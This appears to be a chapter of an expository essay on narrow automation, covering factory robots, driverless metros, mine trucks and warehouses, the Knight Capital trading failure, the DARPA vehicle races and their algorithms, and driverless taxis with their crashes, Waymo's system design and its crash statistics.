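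The standard definition of an industrial robot, which the IFR uses, requires it to be reprogrammable and "multipurpose". The same arm can weld car doors or stack boxes. It becomes narrow when a factory gives it one program, one tool and one fenced cell. Makers of humanoid robots hope to avoid rebuilding factories around the machine, but Industrial Automation India points out that humanoids must first match specialised equipment on speed and reliability.

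Driverless metros began in 1981. They run on closed track, and many have doors along the platform edge that open only when a train has stopped. International Railway Journal cites an older survey in which 85% of stations on automated lines had such doors. With passengers and cars kept off the track, the control system mainly has to locate each train and calculate how far it can safely go. Staff in a control room watch the line, and others help passengers, repair equipment and rescue broken-down trains.

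UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from the international public transport association, counts 2,279 km of fully automated metro in 60 cities at the end of 2023. Only 13 cities had a fully automated line in 2000. Riyadh's network, which opened after that count, is the largest at 176 km, according to Hilotin's Gulf News ranking, *List*.

This growth has been fast but slower than forecast. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) counted 1,026 km in 2018 and projected that the total would triple by 2023 if confirmed projects stayed on schedule, but it slightly more than doubled. Totals also depend on what counts as a metro. Rolling Stock World reports another estimate, partly by UITP, of 1,686 km in 2023 and more than 3,400 km by 2030.

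After more than 40 years, full automation covers only 11% of the world's metro length. The technology for driving the trains is mature, so the main obstacle is probably the cost of rebuilding old lines. A conversion needs new signalling, new or heavily modified trains and barriers at stations. It makes most financial sense when the equipment is due for replacement anyway.

Mines offer a similar advantage because one company controls the roads. Driverless haul trucks entered regular service in 2008 at Codelco's Gabriela Mistral copper mine in Chile, and Rio Tinto began using them in Western Australia the same year. Mining companies now run well over a thousand. The trucks use satellite positioning to follow mapped roads, and a central system assigns their routes. Vehicles with human drivers carry transmitters so that the system can track them. Rio Tinto's controllers supervise its trucks from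 Perth, about 1,500 km away, while people on site operate most of the diggers and maintain the roads and trucks.

Mixing driverless and human-driven vehicles is still risky. In 2014 a driver at a Western Australian iron ore mine turned a water cart into the path of a driverless truck, which braked but could not avoid a collision.

Amazon entered warehouse robotics in 2012 by buying Kiva Systems for $775 million (Fortune, 2025). Kiva's robots read codes on the floor to find their position, slide under a set of shelves and carry it to a worker, who picks out the item. People normally stay out of the area where the robots drive. The robots remove most of the walking from the job but leave the picking, which is harder to automate because the goods vary so much in shape and packaging.

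Field Technologies Online's *Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet* (2025) reports that Amazon deployed its millionth robot in June 2025. Amazon's page on its fulfilment network still gives the total as more than one million. GeekWire puts the number of people employed in the warehouses at about 1.2 million. Most of the robots have a single job. For example, a robotic arm called Robin sorts packages on their way to the loading dock, according to an Amazon guide. Adding robots also creates some work. Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model* quotes a company statement that Amazon's newest centre, in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30% more maintenance and engineering staff.

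Amazon also introduced DeepFleet, which coordinates the robots' routes and makes their travel 10% more efficient. The company calls it a "generative AI foundation model", a term that usually refers to general models, but DeepFleet learned from Amazon's logistics data and directs robot traffic. Judged by what it does, it is a narrow system, so knowing a product's underlying method is not enough to tell how broad its abilities are.

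Simplifying a site for machines works best where one owner controls the whole site and has enough traffic to pay for rebuilding it. Success under those conditions is strong evidence that narrow systems can be useful and highly autonomous, but it is much weaker evidence about places that nobody can rearrange to suit the machine, such as public roads and most homes.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

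Trading software works in an even more orderly environment than a warehouse robot, because all its input is already data in a fixed format. On 1 August 2012, one such system cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

Knight Capital's system split customers' orders for shares into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and they did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight prepared new software that reused the on-switch for the old function. A technician copied this software to seven servers and missed the eighth.

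When the market opened, orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders after it had bought or sold what customers had ordered. It produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Engineers trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the seven good servers, which started Power Peg on those machines as well.

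Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before trading began, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop trading, and the account ended up with positions worth billions. Knight also had no check that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

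A simple independent safety layer would probably have ended the episode within seconds. US rules already required brokers to have such controls, and Knight was fined for not complying. The MCAS accidents were similar in that a better but equally narrow system would have prevented them.

The case counts against the argument that failures in narrow systems stay contained. Power Peg was designed only to send share orders, and that is all it did. But the orders went into a shared market, and 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. Other investors got better or worse prices as a result. How far a failure spreads depends on what the system is connected to and how fast it can act, as well as on how many things it can do.

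### Automating tasks and automating occupations

In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) traced what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. Many had disappeared, mostly because people no longer wanted the service or because a new technology had made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. He attributed only one disappearance, that of the elevator operator, largely to automation.

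An elevator operator had mainly one task, in a closed shaft with doors at fixed places, so the job was an unusually good fit for a narrow system. Even so, the change was slow. According to Fox News, the automatic elevator dates from 1900, but Americans took about five more decades to feel comfortable in one.

Bessen mainly argues that automating most of an occupation can increase the number of jobs in it, while automating all of it eliminates them. Nineteenth-century machines removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose because cloth became cheaper and people bought far more. Cash machines likewise made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers. Teller numbers have since fallen as customers moved to online banking.

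The count of one also depends on a strict test, which excludes an occupation if even a few people still do the work. Telephone operator survived as a census occupation, but the Cato Institute's *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* describes how dial telephones nearly eliminated it as entry-level work, one city at a time. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), who use the same example, argue that demand for a worker drops sharply when a technology covers most of what that worker does. They say that if it covers only a few tasks, people spend more time on the others, and demand may fall only slightly or even rise.

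Narrow systems have therefore taken over a very large number of tasks but very few entire occupations. Supporters of narrow AI can reasonably point to the wealth this produced. But narrow automation tends to stop at the mixture of small, irregular tasks that fills the rest of a working day.

### Scale, intervention rate and operating domain

The scale of these systems is much easier to establish than their intervention rates. Trade bodies and companies count robots and kilometres of track, but their headline figures don't include how often staff have to step in. The table gives the closest available information on interventions.

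| System | Scale | Intervention rate | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million in use in 2025 | No overall figure; staff clear faults and change programs | Mostly fenced cells with parts in known positions |
| Driverless metros | 2,279 km in 60 cities at the end of 2023 | No overall figure; control rooms handle faults | Closed track, usually with platform doors |
| Driverless mine trucks | Well over 1,000 | No overall figure; remote controllers assist | Mapped private roads |
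| Amazon's warehouse robots | More than 1 million | No public figure; about 1.2 million people work in the same warehouses | Mainly marked floors and fixed workstations |
| Learned control of a distillation column | One column in the 2022 test | "Basically" none in 840 hours, according to Yokogawa | One process, with separate safety systems |
| Learned data-centre cooling | Several Google sites in 2018 | No public figure; operators can take over at any time | Cooling equipment, within limits set by operators |
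| Knight Capital's order system | At least 1% of US share trading in 2011–12 | No public figure for normal days; staff took 45 minutes to stop the 2012 failure | Electronic share orders |

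## The DARPA vehicle races, 2004 to 2007

Public roads are harder to adapt for machines than factories or mines are, and in the early 2000s driving was a standard example of work that computers could not do. That view weakened within four years, largely because of three races organised by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency.

### Expectations before the races

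In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers do well at tasks that people can write down as rules. Driving in traffic did not seem to be such a task. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic responds to a constant stream of sights and sounds, and Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that would reproduce this behaviour. People can make the turn without being able to explain fully how.

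The argument assumes that programmers must turn a driver's knowledge into explicit rules and that the machine must handle the same traffic as a person. The race teams partly avoided the need for explicit rules, and the organisers relaxed the traffic requirement.

Computers could already do some driving. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University minivan steered itself for about 98% of a trip across the United States while people worked the pedals. But this was mostly motorway driving, where the main job is to stay in a lane.

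The US Congress wanted a third of the military's ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) reports a consensus that existing research programmes could not deliver the technology in time. DARPA therefore offered a prize open to anyone.

### Results

The first race took place in the Mojave Desert on 13 March 2004. DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle completed a 142-mile course fastest, within a ten-hour limit. Of the 107 teams that registered, 15 qualified and none finished. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went furthest, 7.32 miles, before it ran off a hairpin bend and got stuck on an embankment.

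On 8 October 2005, 23 vehicles attempted a 132-mile desert course for a $2 million prize, and five completed it. Stanford University's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen Touareg, won in 6 hours 54 minutes, 11 minutes ahead of Sandstorm. The fifth finisher, a 30,000-pound truck, took almost 13 hours, which was over the ten-hour limit.

The third race, the Urban Challenge of 3 November 2007, took place in a mock town on a disused air force base in California. Vehicles had to obey traffic law while sharing the streets with each other and about 50 cars driven by people. Eleven vehicles qualified and six finished, three of them without human intervention. The winner was Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe built by a team from Carnegie Mellon, General Motors and other companies. It covered 85 km (53 miles) in 4 hours 10 minutes, which was 19 minutes ahead of Stanford's new car, Junior.

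### How Stanley found the road

Stanley had five laser range finders on its roof, each measuring distances along a line across the ground ahead. As the car moved, these lines swept over the terrain and gave the heights of many points. The software divided the ground into a grid and marked a square as an obstacle if two nearby points differed in height by more than a threshold, such as 15 cm. It marked squares with readings but no such difference as drivable, and squares without readings as unknown.

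This rule worked badly because the software's estimate of the car's tilt was never exact. At 30 metres, an error of half a degree changes a point's apparent height by about 26 cm, so flat ground scanned twice can look like a step. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) reports that the rule marked 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacles. Some of these false obstacles were large enough to force the car off the road.

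The team noticed that the error in a height difference depended on the time between the two readings. Readings taken almost together share the same tilt error, which cancels when the software subtracts one height from the other. Over a longer interval the tilt error drifts and no longer cancels. The team therefore modelled the error in each height difference as random, with a variance proportional to the time between readings. Under this model, a 20 cm step is strong evidence of a rock if the readings are simultaneous, but it may only be drift if they were taken further apart in time.

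A person drove the car over clear ground to provide examples. The software labelled the strip the car had covered as drivable and the strips to either side as obstacles. It adjusted one setting at a time, keeping each change that made the map fit these labels better. The share of drivable ground wrongly marked as obstacles fell from 12.6% to 0.002%.

The lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which was enough for speeds up to 25 mph. The team estimated that Stanley would need to reach 35 mph, so it added a camera that could find the road up to about 70 metres away. Dust, changing light and different surfaces made it impractical to program in what a road looks like. Instead, the software learned the road's appearance during the drive:

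1. It selected a patch of ground ahead that the lasers had found drivable.
2. It located the same patch in the camera image and grouped the pixels by colour.
3. It merged each group with a similar remembered colour, or stored it as a new one. When the memory was full, it discarded the colour with the least support.
4. It marked more distant pixels as drivable if they matched a remembered colour and connected to the original patch.

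The camera could adapt from tarmac to grass in less than a second. But the software classed the grass as undrivable until the car reached it, because the colour was new. The team therefore let the camera control only Stanley's speed. If the camera found no clear road for the next 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 mph and relied on its lasers.

Stanley may have won the race because of its camera. Thrun and colleagues estimate that Stanley would have taken about 7 hours 5 minutes without it, almost exactly Sandstorm's time.

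### Stanley's path and speed

Before the start, a program smoothed DARPA's route into a curve for Stanley to follow. Ten times a second, the planner generated paths that would move the car left or right of this curve, either gently or sharply. It discarded paths that the car could not physically follow. It then scored the rest, with penalties for hitting obstacles, leaving the permitted corridor or straying from the middle of the road. The car could avoid most rocks and fence posts by staying in the middle, without having to detect them.

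A feedback controller then kept the car on the chosen path. Its basic formula was

steering angle = *ψ* + arctan(*k* × *x* / *u*)

where *ψ* is the angle between the car and the path, *x* is the car's sideways distance from the path, *u* is its speed and *k* is a gain. With *k* set to 1, a car that is parallel to its path but one metre away turns its wheels about 11 degrees towards it at 5 metres per second, and about 6 degrees at 10 metres per second. The gentler response at high speed helps keep the car stable.

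Stanley drove at the lowest of several speed limits, which came from the route file, upcoming bends, the slope, the roughness of the ground and any equipment faults. A bump shakes a car roughly twice as hard at twice the speed, so after a hard jolt the software lowered the roughness limit enough to make another such bump tolerable, then raised it gradually. The team based the size of the cut and the rate of recovery on recordings of a person driving on rough ground.

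Stanley slowed in response to sensor readings on 32% of the course, mostly because the ground was rough or steep. Early in the race, the laser data stalled 17 times, for up to 1.1 seconds, causing the software to map false obstacles. Four of these stalls caused large swerves, and one sent the car briefly onto the bank beside the road.

### What changed between 2004 and 2005

DARPA told teams before both races that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could handle the course. Some vehicles in 2004 broke axles or had stuck brakes, but the main problem was software. A DARPA official said some vehicles navigated accurately by satellite but could not sense obstacles, while others detected obstacles that did not exist.

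The 2004 route climbed more and had sharp switchbacks near the start. The 2005 route had more bends and mostly narrower roads, but it began on flat ground, and its hardest mountain pass came near the end. All but one of the 2005 vehicles beat Sandstorm's 2004 distance of 7.32 miles, but this comparison exaggerates the improvement because the first miles in 2005 were easy. Stanley reached its top speed, 38 mph, after 5.4 miles.

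Stanford's test records are better evidence of improvement. The team measured the average distance between failures that required a safety driver to intervene. It rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005, and the car had no such failures in the last 418 miles before the qualifying event. If failures are independent, a car that fails once every 20 miles has less than a 1 in 500 chance of finishing a 132-mile course. Stanford ran some of these tests on the 2004 course, an advantage no team had in the first race.

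Better software and more testing probably explain most of the change, since five vehicles completed a course that was in some respects harder than the previous one. Luck still mattered, because 418 miles without a failure is compatible with a rate of one failure every 140 miles, which would have given Stanley only about a 40% chance of finishing.

A single missing ability could still end a run. In 2005, Cornell University's vehicle rolled against a guard rail during a pause and had to retire because its reversing software did not work.

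### How Boss drove in traffic

Boss used lasers, radar and satellite positioning to locate itself, stationary obstacles and other vehicles. Three layers of software planned its driving. The top layer chose the roads, the middle layer applied traffic rules, and the bottom layer chose the car's exact path.

The route planner treated the map as a network of points joined by lanes. It gave each lane a cost based on travel time, distance and difficulty, then found the cheapest route to the next checkpoint from every point on the map. If Boss missed a turn, a new route was therefore available immediately. When the car found a road blocked, the planner added a penalty to that road:

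*c* = *p* × 2^(−*a*/*h*)

Here *p* is the initial penalty, *a* is the time since Boss last observed the blockage, and *h* is the time the penalty takes to halve. The penalty eventually becomes small enough for the planner to try the road again, in case the blockage is gone.

At a junction with several stop signs, the car that arrives first normally goes first. To determine the order, Boss monitored a small area behind each stop line and recorded when a front bumper entered it. Tracking each car would have been unreliable because cars sometimes disappeared briefly from the sensor data. To settle near-ties, the software treated cars on the right as if they had arrived half a second earlier.

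Boss had an equally simple rule for Levy and Murnane's example, a left turn across oncoming traffic. The software calculated the gap it needed:

required time = time to cross + system delay + safety spacing

Boss then estimated when the nearest oncoming car would arrive, using a cautiously high estimate of that car's speed. Suppose the turn takes 4 seconds, the delay is 0.5 seconds and the spacing is 1 second. Boss needs 5.5 seconds, so it waits if an oncoming car is 50 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second, because that car will arrive in 5 seconds. The gap also had to stay large enough for a full second before Boss moved, in case a car had dropped out of the sensor data.

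On open roads, Boss kept at least one car length from the vehicle ahead for every 10 mph of speed. Before changing lanes, it checked whether each gap in the next lane was big enough and whether it could still reach its next checkpoint.

The bottom layer generated paths to several points ahead, some in the middle of the lane and some to either side. It chose among them by comparing their smoothness and their distance from obstacles and the lane's centre. In car parks, which have no lanes, it searched backwards from the parking space through combinations of position, direction and speed. It found a workable path quickly, then improved it while time allowed.

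### Recovering from errors

Boss also had fallback manoeuvres for when it got stuck. In a blocked lane, it tried to reach points up to about 40 metres ahead, then reversed 10 metres to get a different view. If a second round of attempts failed, it made a U-turn or, on a one-way road, looked for a way forward outside the lane. At a junction, it could try a different exit. If Boss had moved less than a metre in five minutes, it chose a random point nearby and tried to drive there.

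*Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (2009), another article on Boss, attributes much of the car's success to this ability to handle abnormal situations and faults in its own system. During qualifying, for example, Boss's wheels raised a cloud of dust that the software mistook for a solid obstacle, while a tree branch seemed to block the way back. The car turned its wheels back and forth for about a minute before it could continue.

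In the final, Boss swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle whose direction it had misjudged, and ended up so close to a wall that the planner could find no safe path. It started moving again when its position estimate happened to shift by about 2 cm. Later, a software error left a car on Boss's map after it had driven away. Boss waited, then made a U-turn and drove an extra 2.7 km.

Urmson and colleagues identify three points in the race, about one every 18 miles, at which Boss might have requested human help if the rules had allowed it. They estimate that this help would have saved about 15 minutes, and they recommend it for future vehicles because automatic recovery was slow and made the software much more complicated.

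### What the organisers supplied and left out

| | Desert races, 2004 and 2005 | Urban Challenge, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Route | A file of positions, corridor widths and speed limits, two hours before the start | A map of lanes, junctions and parking spaces a day ahead, then a list of checkpoints |
| Other vehicles | In 2005, officials paused slower robots so that faster ones could pass | Other robots and about 50 cars with human drivers |
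| Safety | Chase vehicles with a remote stop | Chase vehicles with a remote pause and stop |
| Missing from the course | Moving traffic | Pedestrians, traffic lights, varied weather and dense traffic |

The 2005 route file contained 2,935 points, so no vehicle had to find its own way across the desert. But in the mountain pass, the permitted corridor lined up poorly with the road, and Stanley drove an average of 66 cm to the right of the corridor's centre. Following the satellite positions blindly would probably have ended Stanley's race.

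The map was even more useful in 2007. Boss's team had written software to work out the shape of unmarked roads but turned it off for the final, because the supplied map and aerial photographs were good enough. DARPA also guaranteed that the parking spaces would be empty.

### The collision between the MIT and Cornell cars

About four and a half hours into the Urban Challenge, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Talos and Cornell's Skynet collided at low speed. Both cars had only minor scrapes and finished the race. The two teams compared their logs, and *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) identifies three causes. The cars' software had trouble matching sensor readings to objects, so it missed slow-moving vehicles and registered obstacles that weren't there. It did not anticipate what the other car would do. It also gave too much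 weight to staying in lane relative to keeping clear of other vehicles.

The first problem came partly from a deliberate compromise. Talos's software divided everything into fixed and moving obstacles, without trying to recognise cars. Fixed objects often seemed to move as Talos drove past and sensed them from new angles. To reduce these false alarms, the team counted an object as moving only if its measured speed exceeded 3 metres per second, about 7 mph. The software could therefore mistake a car creeping forward for a fixed obstacle.

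This had already caused a collision earlier in the race. Caroline, a German entry, was driving slowly towards Talos, whose software classed Caroline as a stationary object and kept trying to steer around it until the two cars touched. Urmson and colleagues count only one collision between vehicles in the final, but Fletcher and colleagues list both.

A person would expect a car stopped in the road to start moving at any moment. Engineers can build that expectation into software without giving it any broad understanding of the world, so better narrow design could probably have prevented these collisions. But engineers have to anticipate each such situation or find it in testing, and ordinary streets contain far more of them than the race course did.

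### From the race course to ordinary roads

The races are good evidence that narrow systems can drive for hours with nobody at the controls, in places much less orderly than a metro tunnel. Stanley and Boss could only drive, and their developers had no general models to help them. In under four years, the best vehicles went from failing after 7 miles of desert to driving 53 miles among other cars.

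Each extension of the domain took a lot of engineering. Stanley could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks. Boss's team tested it in more than 250 driving situations and over more than 3,000 km of autonomous driving, but the finished car still waited as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car. It recognised vehicles only by whether an object had recently moved and whether it was in a lane or car park.

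Levy and Murnane were wrong that the left turn would be hard to capture in rules, at least in a simplified town. Boss needed only a few rules because DARPA had supplied the lanes and kept pedestrians away. Stanley's camera system exposed a different weakness in their argument, since Stanley's developers didn't have to describe what a road looks like and only had to give the software a reliable source of examples. Neither result settled whether a computer could drive in ordinary city traffic, which was the harder part of Levy and Murnane's claim.

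The 2004 result mostly reflected immature software and too little testing, but many observers took it as proof that driverless vehicles were a distant prospect. Success in the Urban Challenge's mock town then led many to think commercial driverless cars were closer than they were. In January 2008, General Motors said it expected to have them on the road by about 2018. Driving was also a poor guide to other physical work, as DARPA's later Robotics Challenge for disaster-response robots showed.

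The optimists underestimated how much more reliable the cars had to become. The 11 finalists drove fewer than 600 miles between them, with two collisions, several close calls and frequent pauses by officials. US drivers had about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles in 2007. The gap is enormous, though the comparison is rough because police would probably never hear about such minor collisions.

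Urmson and colleagues were more cautious, warning that their set of test situations would probably not be enough for a commercial vehicle, because developers can learn to pass the tests without making the car reliable elsewhere. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, a review by Campbell, How and Murray based mainly on their own experience of the Urban Challenge, also describes long-term research problems that remained. Showing with 95% confidence that a car crashes no more than once per 500,000 miles takes about 1.5 million miles of driving without a crash, roughly 800 times as far as Boss had driven in testing.

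## Driverless taxis, 2009 to 2026

Google started building self-driving cars in 2009 with engineers from the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon race teams. By the end of 2010 the cars had completed ten 100-mile routes on ordinary Californian roads. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that the public would be able to use such cars within five years. The first driverless taxi service open to everyone started in 2020, eight years after his prediction.

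Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened that service in Phoenix in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. By November 2026 Waymo was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its cars are SAE Level 4, so they carry no standby driver.

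### Rare cases and proof of safety

Ten demonstration routes revealed little about rare cases, such as water covering the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Suppose there are 10,000 such situations and a car meets each of them once in 10 million miles on average. The car then meets one of the 10,000 about every 1,000 miles. A test fleet that drives a million miles will come across only about 950 of them, so even if engineers fix everything they find, more than 90% of the situations will remain unfixed. After 10 million miles, the fleet will have met 63% of them. Nobody knows the real numbers, and some situations are surely much rarer than once in 10 million miles.

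Software updates can also create new rare cases. Waymo's cars had a feature that stopped them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 an update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a side effect, a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing lights could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists 12 police citations and no collisions. Waymo had installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars by mid-November 2025. A year later NHTSA was investigating whether the fix had worked, according to *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026).

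Even a car that handles rare cases well must drive a very long way before anyone can show that it does. If a fleet has no crashes of a given kind in *n* miles, its true crash rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Waymo estimates that people driving in its cities have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. A driverless fleet would therefore need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it is no worse, and a single crash would raise that to about 23 million. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so showing that a fleet is no worse on deaths would take about 240 million miles without one.

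Waymo started carrying passengers long before it had this evidence. In 2024, its researchers published a comparison with human drivers that covered only 7.1 million driverless miles. Until then, Waymo had to rely mainly on simulation, closed courses and test drives with a person at the wheel. Frequent software updates make the problem worse, because miles driven with old software are weaker evidence about the car on the road today. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes this point in an interview for *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026).

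### The Uber and Cruise crashes

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

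When the software finally detected an emergency, it waited a second before acting, a delay that engineers had added to prevent braking for false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during computer control. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The investigators named this inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor. The driver's job was to watch a machine that rarely needed intervention, and Bainbridge had described the difficulty of staying attentive in such jobs 35 years earlier.

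On 2 October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, injured a woman in San Francisco while driving without a safety driver. A human driver had first hit her and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over, its default response, and dragged her about 20 feet.

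Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits and called the vehicles unsafe for public operation, as Hawkins (2023) reported in *California DMV suspends Cruise's robotaxi permit 'effective immediately'*. The DMV also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

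Better narrow software could have prevented Herzberg's death, because keeping a record of an object's movements does not require broad understanding. The Cruise case is harder because narrow systems often replace judgement with a safe default action, and pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car. Engineers can add a check for that situation, as they can for any case they have thought of, but a human driver would have known to stay still without having practised for it.

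### How Waymo's current system drives

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, that processes the car's sensor data in two ways, one faster than the other.

The fast part is a sensor fusion encoder. It combines camera, radar and lidar data from a short period. Its output includes a list of objects, labels for what they are, and numerical summaries that other parts of the model can use. Each type of sensor makes up for weaknesses in the others. Lidar uses lasers to measure shape and distance precisely, cameras can read signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works in heavy rain or fog.

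The slow part is a vision-language model, which learns from images and text together. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general model, then fine-tuned it on driving. It is mainly for rare cases. If a vehicle is burning ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the fast part may find enough room to pass, while the slow part can recognise the fire as a reason to turn round or take another route. The slow part only supplies hints because vision-language models judge space poorly and are too slow to control a car, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*.

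A third component, the decoder, uses the output of the first two to predict what other road users will do and to propose a trajectory, the path and speed for the car to follow. The car also uses a detailed map as one more source of information.

The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo adapts it into a "teacher" that drives well, then distils the teacher into a smaller "student" that runs on the car's computer. Waymo makes two other teacher-student pairs the same way. One simulates traffic, and the other, which the company calls the Critic, looks for bad driving in recordings and simulations. When the Critic flags a mistake, Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the driving model on them and tests the result in simulation before releasing it.

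The simulator also draws on general models. Waymo built a recent version on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos to generate interactive 3D scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as pictures. Engineers can type a description and get a flooded cul-de-sac, a tornado or an elephant in the road, even if no Waymo car has ever encountered one. This makes it easier to cover events that are rare on real roads, but it helps only if the simulated events resemble real ones and a person or program comes up with the right events to simulate.

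### The validation layer

A separate validation layer checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it, and can reject it. The arrangement resembles the independent safety layer in a chemical plant.

Waymo's validation layer is probably less independent than a plant's safety layer. The plant's layer has its own sensors and very simple logic, whereas Waymo describes its layer as "AI-based". The company also says that the foundation model's explicit list of objects and road features helps with validation. If the layer relies on that list, both the driving software and the check could miss any object that isn't on it. Danger on the road is also harder to express as a limit than danger in a plant. For example, a path between two traffic cones may be physically safe and still lead into a lane where people are working.

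### Fewer, larger models

Early self-driving cars used many specialised modules, such as one to find pedestrians, one to track cars and one to read traffic lights, connected by hand-written code. Waymo says this design became impossible to maintain as the service grew, and it has merged the modules into a few large models. A large model can also learn from the data which details matter, whereas engineers previously had to choose them in advance.

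The merger made the software less modular, but Waymo still calls the new models "specialized". A network that detects pedestrians, follows cars and reads traffic lights does more than any of the old modules, but all of these tasks are part of driving. The number of models in a system is therefore a poor measure of how general it is.

Tesla has gone further towards a single end-to-end network that turns camera images into driving commands. In early 2024, such a network replaced most of the hand-written driving code in the software Tesla sells to car owners, who must still supervise it. The cars have no lidar and do not depend on detailed maps. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued in 2025 that separate modules for seeing and planning lose information at the boundary between them. Some trade-offs are also hard to write down, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or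 briefly cross into an empty oncoming lane, but a network can learn them from examples of people driving.

Waymo's and Tesla's designs differ less than Waymo's objections to pure end-to-end networks suggest. Waymo says that engineers cannot easily find out why such a network made a decision, and that without a separate check, its mistakes directly affect how the car drives. But Waymo also trains its components together from end to end, and Tesla's engineers say their network can output objects and road layout as well as driving commands. Tesla's network may even draw less on general models than Waymo's does, since it learns mainly from driving video.

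The results so far do not settle the argument. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and began giving some rides without one in January 2026. IIHS notes that companies other than Waymo do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

### Crash rates

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

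Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that US regulators require, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same cities, excluding freeways. It adjusts the human rates to reflect the districts where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of them are not reported to police. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which probably makes that comparison slightly less favorable to Waymo.

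Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, a 95% reduction, which corresponds to about 3 crashes against an expected 58. Even if the human benchmark is exactly right, a count that low is consistent with a true reduction anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a reduction that large, but Waymo chose the method. The figure also combines deaths with serious injuries, so it is not separate evidence about deaths.

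In *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) collected federal reports of crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from 2021 to 2024, and removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymos with no human driver were involved in 64 of these reportable crashes, over about 50 million miles.

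Waymo's driverless taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. IIHS found an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries, almost the same as the 82% Waymo reported.

| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless distance | 271.3 million miles, to June 2026 | About 50 million miles, 2021 to 2024 |
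| Crashes counted | Those with injuries or airbag deployment | Those a reasonable person would report to police |
| Human comparison | Police data, adjusted for where Waymo drives | Police data from the same areas and years |
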